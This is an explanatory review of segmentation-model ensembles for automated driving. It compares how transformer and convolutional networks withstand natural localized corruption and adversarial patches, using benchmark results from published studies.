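# Ensembles of segmentation models against natural and adversarial localized corruption

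## Segmentation, localized damage and ensembles

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Automated vehicles use it to map their surroundings from camera images. Neural networks that segment clean images well can fail when low sun, snow, a faulty sensor or a pattern designed to cause errors spoils part of the image. Different kinds of network tend to fail on different kinds of damage, which is the reason for combining them in an ensemble, a set of models (its members) whose outputs are merged into one answer by a fixed or learned rule.

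### From scores to labels

At each pixel, a segmentation model computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores are 2 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for car. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The pixel is labeled with the most probable class, here road. Softmax never changes which class ranks first, so it doesn't affect the labels of a single model. It matters when two models are combined, because their raw scores may be on different scales, while probabilities always run from 0 to 1. Images in Cityscapes, the standard collection of urban driving images, measure 1024 by 2048 pixels, so a model labels about two million pixels in each one.

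Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, give formulas for the two usual measures of success. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels labeled correctly. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, divides the overlap of each class's true and predicted areas by their union, then averages the results over the classes. Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and a model labels all the road correctly but calls 6 of the pedestrian pixels road. Pixel accuracy is 94 percent even though the model mislabels most of the pedestrian. The road scores 90/96, or 0.94, and the pedestrian 4/10, so the mIoU is only 0.67, which makes the failure easier to detect. However, mIoU is a weak test of fine outlines. When Long and colleagues shrank the true label maps by a factor of eight and enlarged them again, the blurred maps still scored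 96.4 percent.

### Why distant pixels matter

A segmentation model can't classify a grey pixel as road, wall or van from its colour alone, so it has to use the surroundings. Long and colleagues write that "global information resolves what while local information resolves where."

Convolutional networks take in a pixel's surroundings gradually. Each layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter's output depends only on the window under it, say 3 by 3 pixels. The output of a second such layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels of the original image, and that of a third on 7 by 7. The part of the input that can affect an output is called its receptive field. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. In the three networks that Long and colleagues adapted, they were 355, 404 and 907 pixels across. Many later designs add a module that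 collects context from even further away. For example, PSPNet averages features over regions of several sizes, and PSANet connects every position to every other.

A transformer cuts the image into small square tiles. It then uses attention, which computes a weight for each pair of tiles and updates the description of each tile with a weighted sum over the others. Any tile can therefore affect any other, even in the first layer. SegFormer is the segmentation transformer most relevant to what follows.

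Network components that use context from distant parts of an image can also spread the effects of damage there. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested this on Cityscapes by altering only static scenery at least 100 pixels from any moving object. The attack aimed to make the networks label the moving objects as the nearest background. It succeeded on practically none of the targeted pixels with a plain convolutional network, but on 60 percent with PSPNet and 65 percent with PSANet. Those two were more accurate on clean images, with mIoUs of 0.73 and 0.72 against 0.66 for the plain network. The attack wasn't small, since it could use all the scenery beyond the 100-pixel limit, but it does isolate the effect of distance. The results also suggest that the size of a receptive field is only an upper limit on how far influence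 extends. Going by the sizes that Long and colleagues give, even the plain network's field probably extends past 100 pixels, yet the distant changes hardly affected its output.

### Damage to part of an image

A localized corruption is a change confined to part of an image. To write it down, let x be the clean image, c(x) the same image with the damage applied everywhere, and M a mask that equals 1 at the damaged pixels and 0 at the rest. The corrupted image is then

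c(x) · M + x · (1 − M),

worked out pixel by pixel, which gives c(x) inside the mask and x outside it. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, use this one formula for natural and adversarial damage alike. Only the function c differs.

Their natural example is sunlight that falls on some regions of the picture. For instance, a low sun might wash out a stretch of road while the pavement beside it stays in ordinary light. Here c brightens the pixels, and nobody chose the result. An adversarial example comes from *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025), which pastes a computed square of 200 by 200 pixels into the middle of Cityscapes street scenes. In the illustrated case, a convolutional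 network called PIDNet-L then mislabels pixels in the middle of the road as classes such as fence or sidewalk, including some pixels outside the square. A car acting on these labels might brake hard or swerve.

That square covers 40,000 of about 2.1 million pixels, or 1.9 percent. If the network misclassified only the pixels under it, accuracy over the whole image would fall by less than two percentage points. Errors scattered across the road ahead could cause the same fall. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately inside and outside the mask. Corrupted-region accuracy, measured inside, shows how well the model can repair the damage from the surrounding pixels. Clean-region accuracy, measured outside, shows how far the damage spreads. Under attack they report only clean-region accuracy, since almost any model scores close to zero inside a region that an attacker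 controls.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

In one kind of attack, the attacker may alter every pixel inside the mask but may change each colour value by at most a small amount ε. With ε = 16/255, a value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can shift by at most 16. To find a damaging change, the attacker computes how the model's error responds to each value inside the mask, nudges every value in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this many times without exceeding the limit. The changed pixels need not be the ones the attacker wants mislabelled. Nakka and Salzmann give the example of a sticker on a building that makes the model label nearby cars and pedestrians as background.

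The other kind is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern meant for printing. It has no limit ε, since a patch attack may change the pixels in its area by any amount, as *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) notes. The constraints come from the physical world instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues computed patches to work on average over many images and over random changes of position, scale, lighting and noise. They added penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for patterns that aren't smooth, then printed a patch on a billboard and photographed it outdoors. They found their attacks "notably less effective in the real world" and questioned how much such attacks matter in practice for driving. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), by contrast,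 describes a poster of 1 by 2 metres that hid its target.

The size-limited attack is not very realistic on a street, because the attacker needs control of the image data after the camera has recorded it. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, point out that anyone with that much control has more effective ways to attack the system. In contrast, anyone with a printer can put a patch on a billboard or road sign. Size-limited attacks are still worth studying because, as Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues say, they approximate the worst case and so measure how fragile a model is. But results for one kind of attack don't automatically carry over to the other. On a given image and region, a patch with free pixel values can do anything a size-limited change can do, and more. A printed patch loses much of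 that advantage because it has to work across many views that its maker never saw.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full access to the model's weights to compute the direction of each nudge. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model and uses it against another, hoping that both make the same mistake. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. In image classification, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) left out attacks made without access to the model because they rarely succeeded when only half a percent of the image could change.

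If an attacker computes a patch against one member of an ensemble, it reaches the other members only by transfer. Shekhar and colleagues observe that if patches transferred well, a diversity of models would be a poor defence. To avoid relying on transfer, an attacker can use a joint attack, which computes the change against all the members at once or against their merged output. An ensemble may resist transfer attacks well and still fail against a joint one, so a claim that it is robust means little unless we know which attack it faced.

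### The proposal

The evidence for expecting transformers and convolutional networks to fail differently comes largely from image classification, where a model gives one label to the whole image. Gu and colleagues trained a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size in the same way, then damaged some of the 196 tiles in each image. With natural damage to 96 tiles, the transformer misclassified 7.4 percent of the images that both models had classified correctly when clean, and the convolutional network misclassified 18.2 percent. With a single adversarial tile, the transformer misclassified 61.5 percent and the convolutional network 30.6 percent. They attribute both results to the transformer's attention, which gives little weight to naturally damaged tiles but can be drawn to a tile designed by an attacker.

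Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found a broadly similar contrast among 14 segmentation models, though the two groups overlap in design because several of the convolutional networks also contain attention or context modules.

Their proposal follows from this. Take one model that withstands natural damage, a SegFormer, and one that withstands attack, a convolutional network such as DeepLabV3. Run both on the same image. At every pixel, average their softmax probabilities with a weight γ,

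g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂,

where f₁ is the attack-resistant model and f₂ the SegFormer, and label the pixel with the class that comes out highest. The weight is the same for every pixel and every image, and neither model needs any retraining. Merging segmentation models was nothing new in itself: Long and colleagues already listed ensembles among the common ingredients of pixel-labelling systems in 2014. The new part is the purpose, which is to cover natural and adversarial localized damage with one system. The four researchers behind it, Giulia Marchiori Pietrosanti, Giulio Rossolini, Alessandro Biondi and Giorgio Buttazzo, work at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa.

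They also set a demanding standard, because they compare the pair with whichever member is the specialist for each threat. For natural damage, the error is the fraction of the SegFormer's corrupted-region accuracy that the pair loses. If the SegFormer labels 60 percent of the damaged pixels correctly and the pair 54 percent, the natural error is 10 percent. For attacks, the error is the fraction of the convolutional network's clean-region accuracy that the pair loses under a joint attack, computed directly on the merged output. An ideal pair would bring both errors to zero or below at the same value of γ. It should also be at least as accurate on undamaged images as the better of its two members, since most of the images a vehicle processes are undamaged. Whether any pair meets these criteria has to be tested experimentally, and Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues call their own ensemble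 tests "a preliminary step" in the version published in *Pattern Recognition*.

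## How networks respond to natural damage in part of an image

The choice of a SegFormer as the ensemble member that handles natural damage is based on tests of single models. Most earlier tests damaged the whole image. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, ran variants of one convolutional model, DeepLabv3+, on almost 400,000 corrupted images from Cityscapes and two other collections. They found that the more accurate variants usually withstood corruption better. But when noise covers the whole image, no undamaged pixels remain for comparison, so the test can't show whether errors spread from damaged areas to intact ones. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure this spread.

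### The benchmark

The researchers tested 14 pretrained models that are fast enough for many real-time uses. Two are SegFormers, B0 and B1. The other 12 are convolutional networks from six families: ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet, PSPNet, PIDNet and DeepLabV3. The test images are the 500 Cityscapes validation images, resized to save computation.

A program divides each image into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and damages each tile with probability r, using a new random pattern for every image. At r = 0.5, half the image is damaged on average. The damage is either extra brightness, synthetic snow or Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every colour value. Each type has five severity levels, modelled on those in ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs for testing image classifiers. The scores are averages over five runs, with the same random seeds for every model.

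When r is 0.5, intact pixels are rarely far from damage. A tile not on the image border shares sides with four others, and the chance that all four are intact is 1 in 16. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how errors spread over short distances.

Let correctᵢ equal 1 if the model labels pixel i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Mᵢ equal 1 at damaged pixels and 0 elsewhere, as before. For one image, the two region scores are

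corrupted-region accuracy = Σ correctᵢ · Mᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

clean-region accuracy = Σ correctᵢ · (1 − Mᵢ) / Σ (1 − Mᵢ),

where the sums run over all pixels. The benchmark averages each score over the images. To compare models that start from different levels, it also uses the relative corruption error,

RCE = (A₀ − A) / A₀,

where A is the accuracy in a region after the damage and A₀ the accuracy in the same region of the undamaged image. A model that falls from 80 to 60 has an RCE of 0.25.

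### What "accuracy" means in the published scores

These formulas count every pixel in a region equally, but the published numbers look more like averages over classes. PSPNet scores 81.6 on undamaged images in the benchmark. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports a pixel accuracy of 96.2, a class-averaged accuracy of 87.6 and an mIoU of 80.1 for a PSPNet on Cityscapes. Resizing the images might lower pixel accuracy by a few points, but is unlikely to lower it by nearly fifteen. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also label their column of undamaged scores "MAcc", a common abbreviation for class-averaged accuracy. The scores under light damage start at about the same level, so they probably use the same average.

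In the earlier example of the road and the pedestrian, pixel accuracy was 94 percent, but the class average would be only 70, the mean of 100 for the road and 40 for the pedestrian. Cityscapes is usually evaluated on 19 classes, so a model that labeled four of them perfectly and missed the other fifteen would score 21, even if those four covered most of the picture. Low scores inside the damaged area therefore don't mean that nearly every pixel there is wrong. Comparisons between models are still valid, though they give rare classes such as riders as much weight as the road.

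### Results under noise, snow and brightness

The table shows the scores at r = 0.5 and severity 5, the harshest level, for both SegFormers and five of the convolutional networks. Each pair gives the score inside the damaged tiles, then the score outside them.

| Model | Undamaged | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 / 77.7 | 21.1 / 74.5 | 66.0 / 78.6 |
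| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 34.8 / 73.0 | 19.6 / 69.9 | 62.0 / 75.7 |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 82.3 | 22.4 / 70.7 | 19.8 / 68.2 | 53.7 / 74.1 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 / 58.1 | 22.3 / 66.1 | 64.8 / 73.0 |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 76.7 | 20.2 / 57.6 | 25.2 / 59.9 | 59.2 / 69.4 |
| DDRNet-23 | 83.2 | 13.7 / 59.8 | 18.5 / 65.1 | 51.2 / 72.5 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 / 59.8 | 11.6 / 60.4 | 49.1 / 71.6 |

The two kinds of network differ most clearly under Gaussian noise. SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3-ResNet are almost equally accurate on undamaged images, at 80.9 and 80.6. Inside the noisy tiles, SegFormer-B1 scores 42.2 and DeepLabV3-ResNet 16.3. Outside them, the scores are 77.7 and 58.1. Relative to their scores on whole undamaged images, SegFormer-B1 loses 4 percent of its accuracy on intact pixels and DeepLabV3-ResNet loses 28 percent. At severity 1, their scores outside the noise are much closer,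 at 80.2 and 76.4.

Inside the snow, all the models except PSPNet score between 18 and 26, with DeepLabV3-MobileNet slightly ahead of the rest. But DeepLabV3-MobileNet is among the worst at containing the damage. Outside the snow, its score drops to 59.9, the third-lowest of the 14 models, while SegFormer-B1 keeps 74.5. Brightness does less harm, and inside the brightened tiles DeepLabV3-ResNet comes within about a point of SegFormer-B1.

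Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also varied the amount of damage, r, at severity 3. When snow covered only a small part of the image, the two DeepLabV3 models matched the SegFormers both inside and outside the snow, so the benchmark gives no strong reason to prefer a SegFormer for a little snow on the lens. As the snow spread, the error of the convolutional networks grew faster than that of the SegFormers. With noise, the SegFormers were clearly ahead even when the damaged area was small.

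The convolutional networks also vary widely. BiSeNet-R101 scores 70.7 outside the worst noise, only 2.3 points below SegFormer-B0. With a smaller backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, BiSeNet scores 62.4 with ResNet-18 and 43.4 in its lightest version. This 27-point spread within one convolutional family is larger than the 20-point gap between SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3-ResNet. Accuracy on clean images does not predict the ranking across families, although the pattern that Kamann and Rother found for variants of DeepLabv3+ might suggest that it would. DDRNet-23 has the highest score on clean images of all 14 models but loses 23 points outside the noise, while SegFormer-B0 starts four points lower and loses only six.

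### Does attention explain the difference?

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues believe that the SegFormers' advantage comes largely from attention, which would let a SegFormer label a noisy stretch of road by using features from clean road elsewhere in the image, even when the noisy part is too damaged to provide any useful features. They cite Gu and colleagues' work on image classification in support, but they didn't test the explanation on their segmentation models. One test would be to measure how much weight the SegFormers give to damaged and undamaged tiles. A stronger test would be to replace the attention layers with convolutions, train both versions in the same way and see whether the advantage disappears.

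The snow results fit this explanation poorly. If attention let the SegFormers fill in damaged areas from their surroundings, they should also perform best inside the snow, and they don't. Snowflakes, unlike noise, have shapes that may mislead attention, but that would need its own evidence.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 trained segmentation models on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, applied to entire images at severity 3. It ranks each model by its worst mIoU over the 15. Models with transformer backbones did significantly better than those with convolutional ones, and DeepLabV3 did poorly. These images have no clean area for attention to borrow from, so borrowing can't explain the transformers' lead. A simpler explanation is that their features are less sensitive to corruption. That would also help to explain the results for localized damage, because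 a network that makes fewer mistakes inside the damaged tiles has fewer to pass on to neighbouring tiles. Borrowing could contribute to those results too, but this benchmark can't separate the two effects.

Even the whole-image result doesn't cleanly compare transformers with convolutional networks. InternImage withstood corruption best in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*. The study counts it as a transformer, but it is a recent convolutional network built from deformable convolutions, which are filters that can shift the points they sample to suit the image. Transformer backbones also did better in the study's separate tests on object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects instead of labeling pixels. But ConvNeXt-B, another recent convolutional network, was about as robust as they were, while the older ResNets did much worse. Some of the difference in robustness may come from comparing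 newer networks with older ones, which differ in their training as well as in their architecture.

### Architecture or pretraining

The benchmark's only transformers are SegFormer B0 and B1, the two smallest in a family that runs up to B5. They differ from the convolutional networks in pretraining, training recipe and output layers as well as in attention, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of these differences. A better comparison would keep the architecture fixed and change only the pretraining, in which a network learns general visual features before learning to segment street scenes.

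The 2024 BRAVO challenge made such a comparison. Its main track allowed training only on Cityscapes and tested models on six sets of altered or unusual images. According to *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024), these included 308 street scenes with synthetic light flares and 500 with synthetic raindrops on the lens. These effects resemble glare and a dirty lens more closely than noisy square tiles do. The other sets contained bad weather, strange objects and replaced backgrounds.

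Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe their winning entry in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They added a simple output layer to DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabeled images, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They also compared two kinds of pretraining on a small vision transformer. Its mIoU, averaged over all the image sets except the one with real photographs of strange objects, was 66.5 with DINOv2 pretraining and 44.9 with DeiT III, which learned from the much smaller ImageNet-1K collection. The network size, output layer and fine-tuning were the same, so the difference of almost 22 points must come from the pretraining.

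By contrast, the entries with different architectures were close together. SegFormer-B5, the largest SegFormer, reached 67.4, and an entry built on a convolutional DeepLabv3+ reached 65.3. The comparison is limited because different teams prepared the models and the images contained no Gaussian noise, the corruption that produced the largest gaps in the benchmark of Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues. Still, the results suggest that choosing an ensemble member because it is a transformer could be a mistake, since a transformer with weak pretraining did far worse than the convolutional network.

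The scores for flares and raindrops alone are less informative. For each set, the challenge combines mIoU with five measures of how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. On this combined score, DINOv2 pretraining gets 72.9 on raindrops, against 65.6 for DeiT III, and 70.6 on flares, against 71.4. Kerssies and colleagues observe that less accurate models tend to do better on the measure of how well a model identifies its own errors, so the combined score may hide a real difference in accuracy. The challenge also leaves out pixels under the brightest parts of a flare, which makes the flare score similar to clean-region accuracy, although it still includes areas under the fainter parts.

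*U-SEG* (2026), a later study inspired by the BRAVO results, failed to reproduce DINOv2's advantage and found that other backbones often did as well or better. When trained on Cityscapes, DINOv2 was less accurate at ordinary segmentation than even a basic ResNet-50. Longer training, different starting points and freezing most of the network didn't help. On ADE20K, a more varied collection of scenes, a small DINOv2 model easily beat the ResNet-50, and *U-SEG* concludes that Cityscapes is too uniform to train DINOv2 well. Kerssies and colleagues also trained on Cityscapes but didn't have this problem. They used a learning rate ten times lower for the pretrained weights than for the rest of the network, which may have preserved more of what the model learned in pretraining, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

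### Occlusion and missing tiles

Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, tests more directly whether a model can use what remains visible. *PoseBench* (2026) compares ten families of pretrained vision models, most of them transformers, on recognizing the pose of objects. As the visible part of an object shrank to less than a quarter, DINOv2 lost the least accuracy, while BEiT and a transformer pretrained on labeled images lost the most. DeiT III hardly declined, but only because its accuracy was low to begin with, which shows how relative measures such as RCE can make a bad model look robust. The results again show models of similar architecture behaving differently after different pretraining, though the task isn't segmentation.

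*Seeing Through the Tool* (2026) tests versions of SAM, a family of models that outline a chosen object, on medical images where surgical instruments hide part of the tissue. Two medical versions, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, lost 41 to 60 percent of their accuracy on the visible tissue under heavy occlusion. The study suggests that training on clean, curated medical images made them dependent on unobstructed outlines. A medical version of the newer SAM 3 kept part of the original's robustness, which the study tentatively attributes to SAM 3's architecture, so training may not be the only factor.

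In the same study, results depended heavily on which pixels were scored. SAM 3 fell behind the older SAM 2 on one dataset under heavy occlusion when the score covered the whole object, including the hidden part. The study separates robustness on visible tissue from the tendency to guess the outline of hidden tissue, and a model can have one without the other. Measuring accuracy separately in corrupted and clean regions makes a similar distinction in street scenes.

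Missing patches can severely reduce a convolutional network's accuracy. In *Instant Video Models* (2025), DeepLabv3+ labeled frames from VIPER, a collection of synthetic driving videos. Its mIoU was only 0.060 when patches were missing, compared with 0.377 when the frames were merely distorted. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, it was 0.051. Adding small trained modules that stabilize the network's output from one frame to the next raised the scores to 0.405 with missing patches and 0.399 with impulse noise, presumably in part because earlier frames still contained what the damage had hidden. Since the network itself was still convolutional and a vehicle's camera records video, such modules might be an alternative to adding a transformer, at least for damage that changes from frame to frame. They would help less with dirt that stays in the same place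 on the lens.

### Synthetic and real damage

Nearly all of these tests use artificial damage. To see how well such damage predicts performance in real conditions, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares the scores of models trained on Cityscapes with their scores on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The models' average scores over the 15 synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with their scores on the real photographs. The correlation was also strong for synthetic snow alone, but weak for fog and for brightness. The snow scores of Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues are therefore probably a better guide to performance in real bad weather than their brightness scores, even though their example of natural damage was sunlight on part of the image.

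This correlation comes from damage to whole images. Localized damage adds a complication because the benchmark's damaged tiles end in straight lines, whereas real glare usually fades out gradually. A network might treat such a line as the edge of an object and mislabel intact pixels next to it. Some of the loss outside the damaged tiles could therefore come from these artificial borders rather than from the snow or noise itself. Repeating the test with soft-edged masks would show how much of the loss the borders cause.

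## How networks respond to adversarial changes in part of an image

DeepLabV3-ResNet mislabels far more intact pixels near heavy noise than SegFormer-B1, yet Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use it as an attack-resistant member of their ensembles. That makes sense only if adversarial damage spreads differently from noise. Testing this is harder than adding noise to tiles, because the tester has to search for the worst perturbation, and a weak search makes a fragile model look robust.

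### Why one perturbation rarely fools every pixel

A localized attack uses two masks. As before, M marks the pixels that may change, while the fooling region F marks the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to spoil. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

Σ L(fᵢ(x + M · δ), yᵢ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε,

where the sum runs over the pixels i in F. Here fᵢ is the model's output at pixel i, yᵢ is the true label, and L is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class.

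Each pixel in F adds a term to the sum, but all the terms depend on the same few values inside M. Suppose increasing one of those values raises the loss at a road pixel by 3 and lowers it at a car pixel by 2. The sum goes up by 1, so the attack increases the value, even though this makes the network harder to fool at the car pixel. When the sum covers hundreds of thousands of pixels, the attack tends to change the values in the direction that raises the loss for the classes covering the most area.

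Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues perturbed a 100 by 100 region in the centre of a street scene. They attacked the road, the sky and the cars separately, and each attack caused errors in different parts of the label map. When they attacked all classes at once, the result looked much like the road attack, probably because most of the pixels were road. Attacks on pixels of the same class can conflict too. An attack on the cars alone fooled only some of the car pixels. A second attack, aimed only at the car pixels that were still labelled correctly, fooled more of them, and a third fooled still more.

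Cross-entropy keeps growing after a pixel is misclassified, so an attack can keep increasing the loss on pixels it has already fooled. To address this when making their patches, Nesti and colleagues split the loss into one part for pixels that are still correct and another for pixels that are already wrong, and weighted the first part by the share of pixels still correct. The search therefore first spreads the errors and later strengthens them. On ICNet, this version converged after about 25 passes over the training images. The ordinary loss was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

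The conflict depends on how much of the image the attacker controls. An attacker who can change the whole image can fool each pixel through its own surroundings, whereas in a localized attack one small region has to fool every pixel. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, perturbed a whole Cityscapes image and fooled an ordinary PSPNet on 99.18 percent of the pixels. No colour value changed by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so rounding the image to whole numbers would erase the attack. With changes of up to 8/255, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, reduced the pixel accuracy of ordinary PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes from 93 percent to zero.

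The number of possible perturbations limits how many pixels' labels an attack can control. With ε = 16/255, each colour value in a 100 by 100 region can take at most 33 whole-number values. The region has 30,000 colour values, so there are at most 33³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁵⁵⁵⁵, different perturbations. With 19 classes, n pixels have 19ⁿ possible label maps, which exceeds the number of perturbations once n passes about 35,600. An attack confined to the region therefore cannot produce every possible label map for more pixels than that. Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, make a related argument from the complexity of the network. They estimate that a patch of 2 by 2 pixels could produce every possible label map on DeepLabV3 only within an area of 21 by 21 pixels or less.

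These limits apply to an attacker who wants to choose the labels. An attacker who just wants errors can accept any of 18 wrong classes at each pixel, and the counting argument doesn't rule out errors at every pixel. In one Cityscapes image, Kontár and Horváth changed the labels of 7,461 pixels with a 2 by 2 patch on the headlight of a parked car.

### Accumulating the errors of several attacks

Since one perturbation may leave vulnerable pixels untouched, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues run several in turn. Their procedure, which they call region-aware multi-attack analysis, works as follows:

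1. Run the model on the clean image and mark every pixel it labels correctly. These pixels form the first fooling region.
2. Starting from the clean image, compute a perturbation inside M that raises the loss over the fooling region.
3. Run the model on the perturbed image. Wherever a pixel in the fooling region is now wrong, copy its wrong label into an accumulated map.
4. Remove those pixels from the fooling region.
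5. Repeat from step 2 with the same M, for a chosen number of attacks, and score the accumulated map.

Once the accumulated map records a pixel as an error, the pixel stays an error, even if the model labels it correctly under later perturbations. Suppose the model labels eight of an image's ten pixels correctly. The first attack makes it mislabel four of those eight. The second makes it mislabel two of the remaining four, but the model labels three of the first four correctly again. The first perturbed image then has four correct pixels and the second has five, while the accumulated map has only two.

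The map therefore records, for each pixel, whether at least one of the tested perturbations can fool the model there. It overstates the damage in any one perturbed image. It may also miss vulnerable pixels, because a longer search or a different method could find more. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity instead run ten attacks on each image and keep the single most damaging result, so each score describes one actual perturbed image. That's the better measure of what an attacker could do to a car at a given moment, since a camera delivers one image at a time. The accumulated map is more useful for finding parts of a scene where no tested perturbation can fool the model.

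### Results for single models

The main comparison of the 14 models used three attacks of 50 steps each on a square region in the centre of the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues resized the Cityscapes images as Nakka and Salzmann had done. If they used the same size, 512 by 1024 pixels, a 100 by 100 region covers 1.9 percent of the image and a 200 by 200 region covers 7.6 percent. All scores are clean-region accuracy.

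With the smaller region, the transformers' reported accuracy on unaltered pixels falls from 0.73 to 0.25 at a limit of 16/255, a loss of about two thirds, and to 0.17 at 32/255. DeepLabV3-ResNet is much more robust here, although the transformers were more robust under noise. PSPNet is also convolutional, but its accuracy drops sharply when the region grows to 200 by 200. The starting value of 0.73 is lower than the 79.3 and 80.9 that the SegFormers score on undamaged images in the natural tests, so relative errors are safer to compare than raw scores.

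With the 200 by 200 region and a limit of 16/255, the SegFormers' relative error is about 0.6 after one attack and about 0.95 after five. Only the first figure describes the damage from a single perturbation, and that damage is already severe. In the SegFormer example that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues illustrate, each attack spoils different classes, so much of the rise to 0.95 probably comes from adding up separate errors. In their PSPNet example, the third perturbation affects the entire image by itself, even though the first two did not. Leaving out the pixels that earlier attacks had already fooled uncovered this stronger attack, so a standard single attack can also underestimate how much damage one perturbation can do.

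Running the attack search for 200 or 250 steps instead of 50 raised the error further. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues consider 50 steps enough for comparing models, but the absolute scores probably overstate the robustness of all of them. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity found that no attack in their set was the most effective in every case, and that different models were often vulnerable to different attacks. When they retested a PSPNet that its developers had trained on attacked images and reported as fairly robust, its pixel accuracy on Cityscapes fell from 92.8 to 0.01 percent. The 14-model benchmark uses only one kind of attack, so a more varied set might narrow DeepLabV3-ResNet's lead.

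The whole-image result also helps explain that lead. An ordinary DeepLabV3 loses all its accuracy when an attacker can make tiny changes across the whole image, so its features can't be hard to disturb. It must withstand attacks on a central region because the disturbance doesn't spread far.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues compared adversarial changes at the centre of the image with changes in the bottom-left corner, where a convolutional network's receptive fields cover less of the image. The SegFormers were almost as vulnerable in the corner as at the centre. For BiSeNet-R101 and PSPNet, the relative error fell by only about 0.05 and 0.06. This matters on a street because billboards and road signs usually appear towards the side of the picture, and an attacker who uses one loses little effectiveness against these models.

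### How the damage travels

In a SegFormer, an attacker can exploit the way attention sets its weights. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each tile's features. To update a tile, the layer scores how well its query matches each tile's key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The tile's new description is the weighted sum of the values. If there are 1,000 tiles and all the scores are equal, each tile has a weight of 0.001. If an attacker changes one tile so that its score is 7 higher than the rest, its weight becomes e⁷ / (e⁷ + 999), or about 0.52, and more than half of the new description comes from the attacked tile. If the attacked tile's key matches the queries of many tiles, the same thing happens to all of them, however far away they are.

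Pooling gives the attacker less influence. When PSPNet averages features over a large area, each position has a fixed weight, so an attacked region counts in proportion to its size. The attacker can make the features in that region extreme but can't increase their weight. This may be why PSPNet withstands attacks on a small region but collapses when the region is larger. In a chain of plain convolutions, the disturbance can only spread from one window to the next, mixing with clean features at every step.

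Nakka and Salzmann's experiments allow a fairly clean comparison of these routes because four of their five networks share a backbone and differ mainly in how they collect context. The fifth, DRN, uses dilated convolutions, which are filters with gaps between the points they sample. The table gives results from two tests on Cityscapes. In the distance test, the attacker could again change only static scenery, this time at least 50 or 150 pixels from moving objects. The table reports the share of targeted pixels that the network labelled as the attacker intended. In the fixed-region test, they learned one perturbation for the centre of the picture from 100 images and applied it to 400 others. Here the table reports the share of all pixels whose label changed.

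| Network | Source of context | Clean mIoU | Fooled from 50 px | Fooled from 150 px | Region of 2.3% | Region of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | plain convolutions | 0.66 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 18% |
| DRN | dilated convolutions | 0.64 | 22% | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| DANet | attention | 0.67 | 81% | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| PSPNet | pooling | 0.73 | 73% | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| PSANet | links between all positions | 0.72 | 71% | 47% | 60% | 90% |

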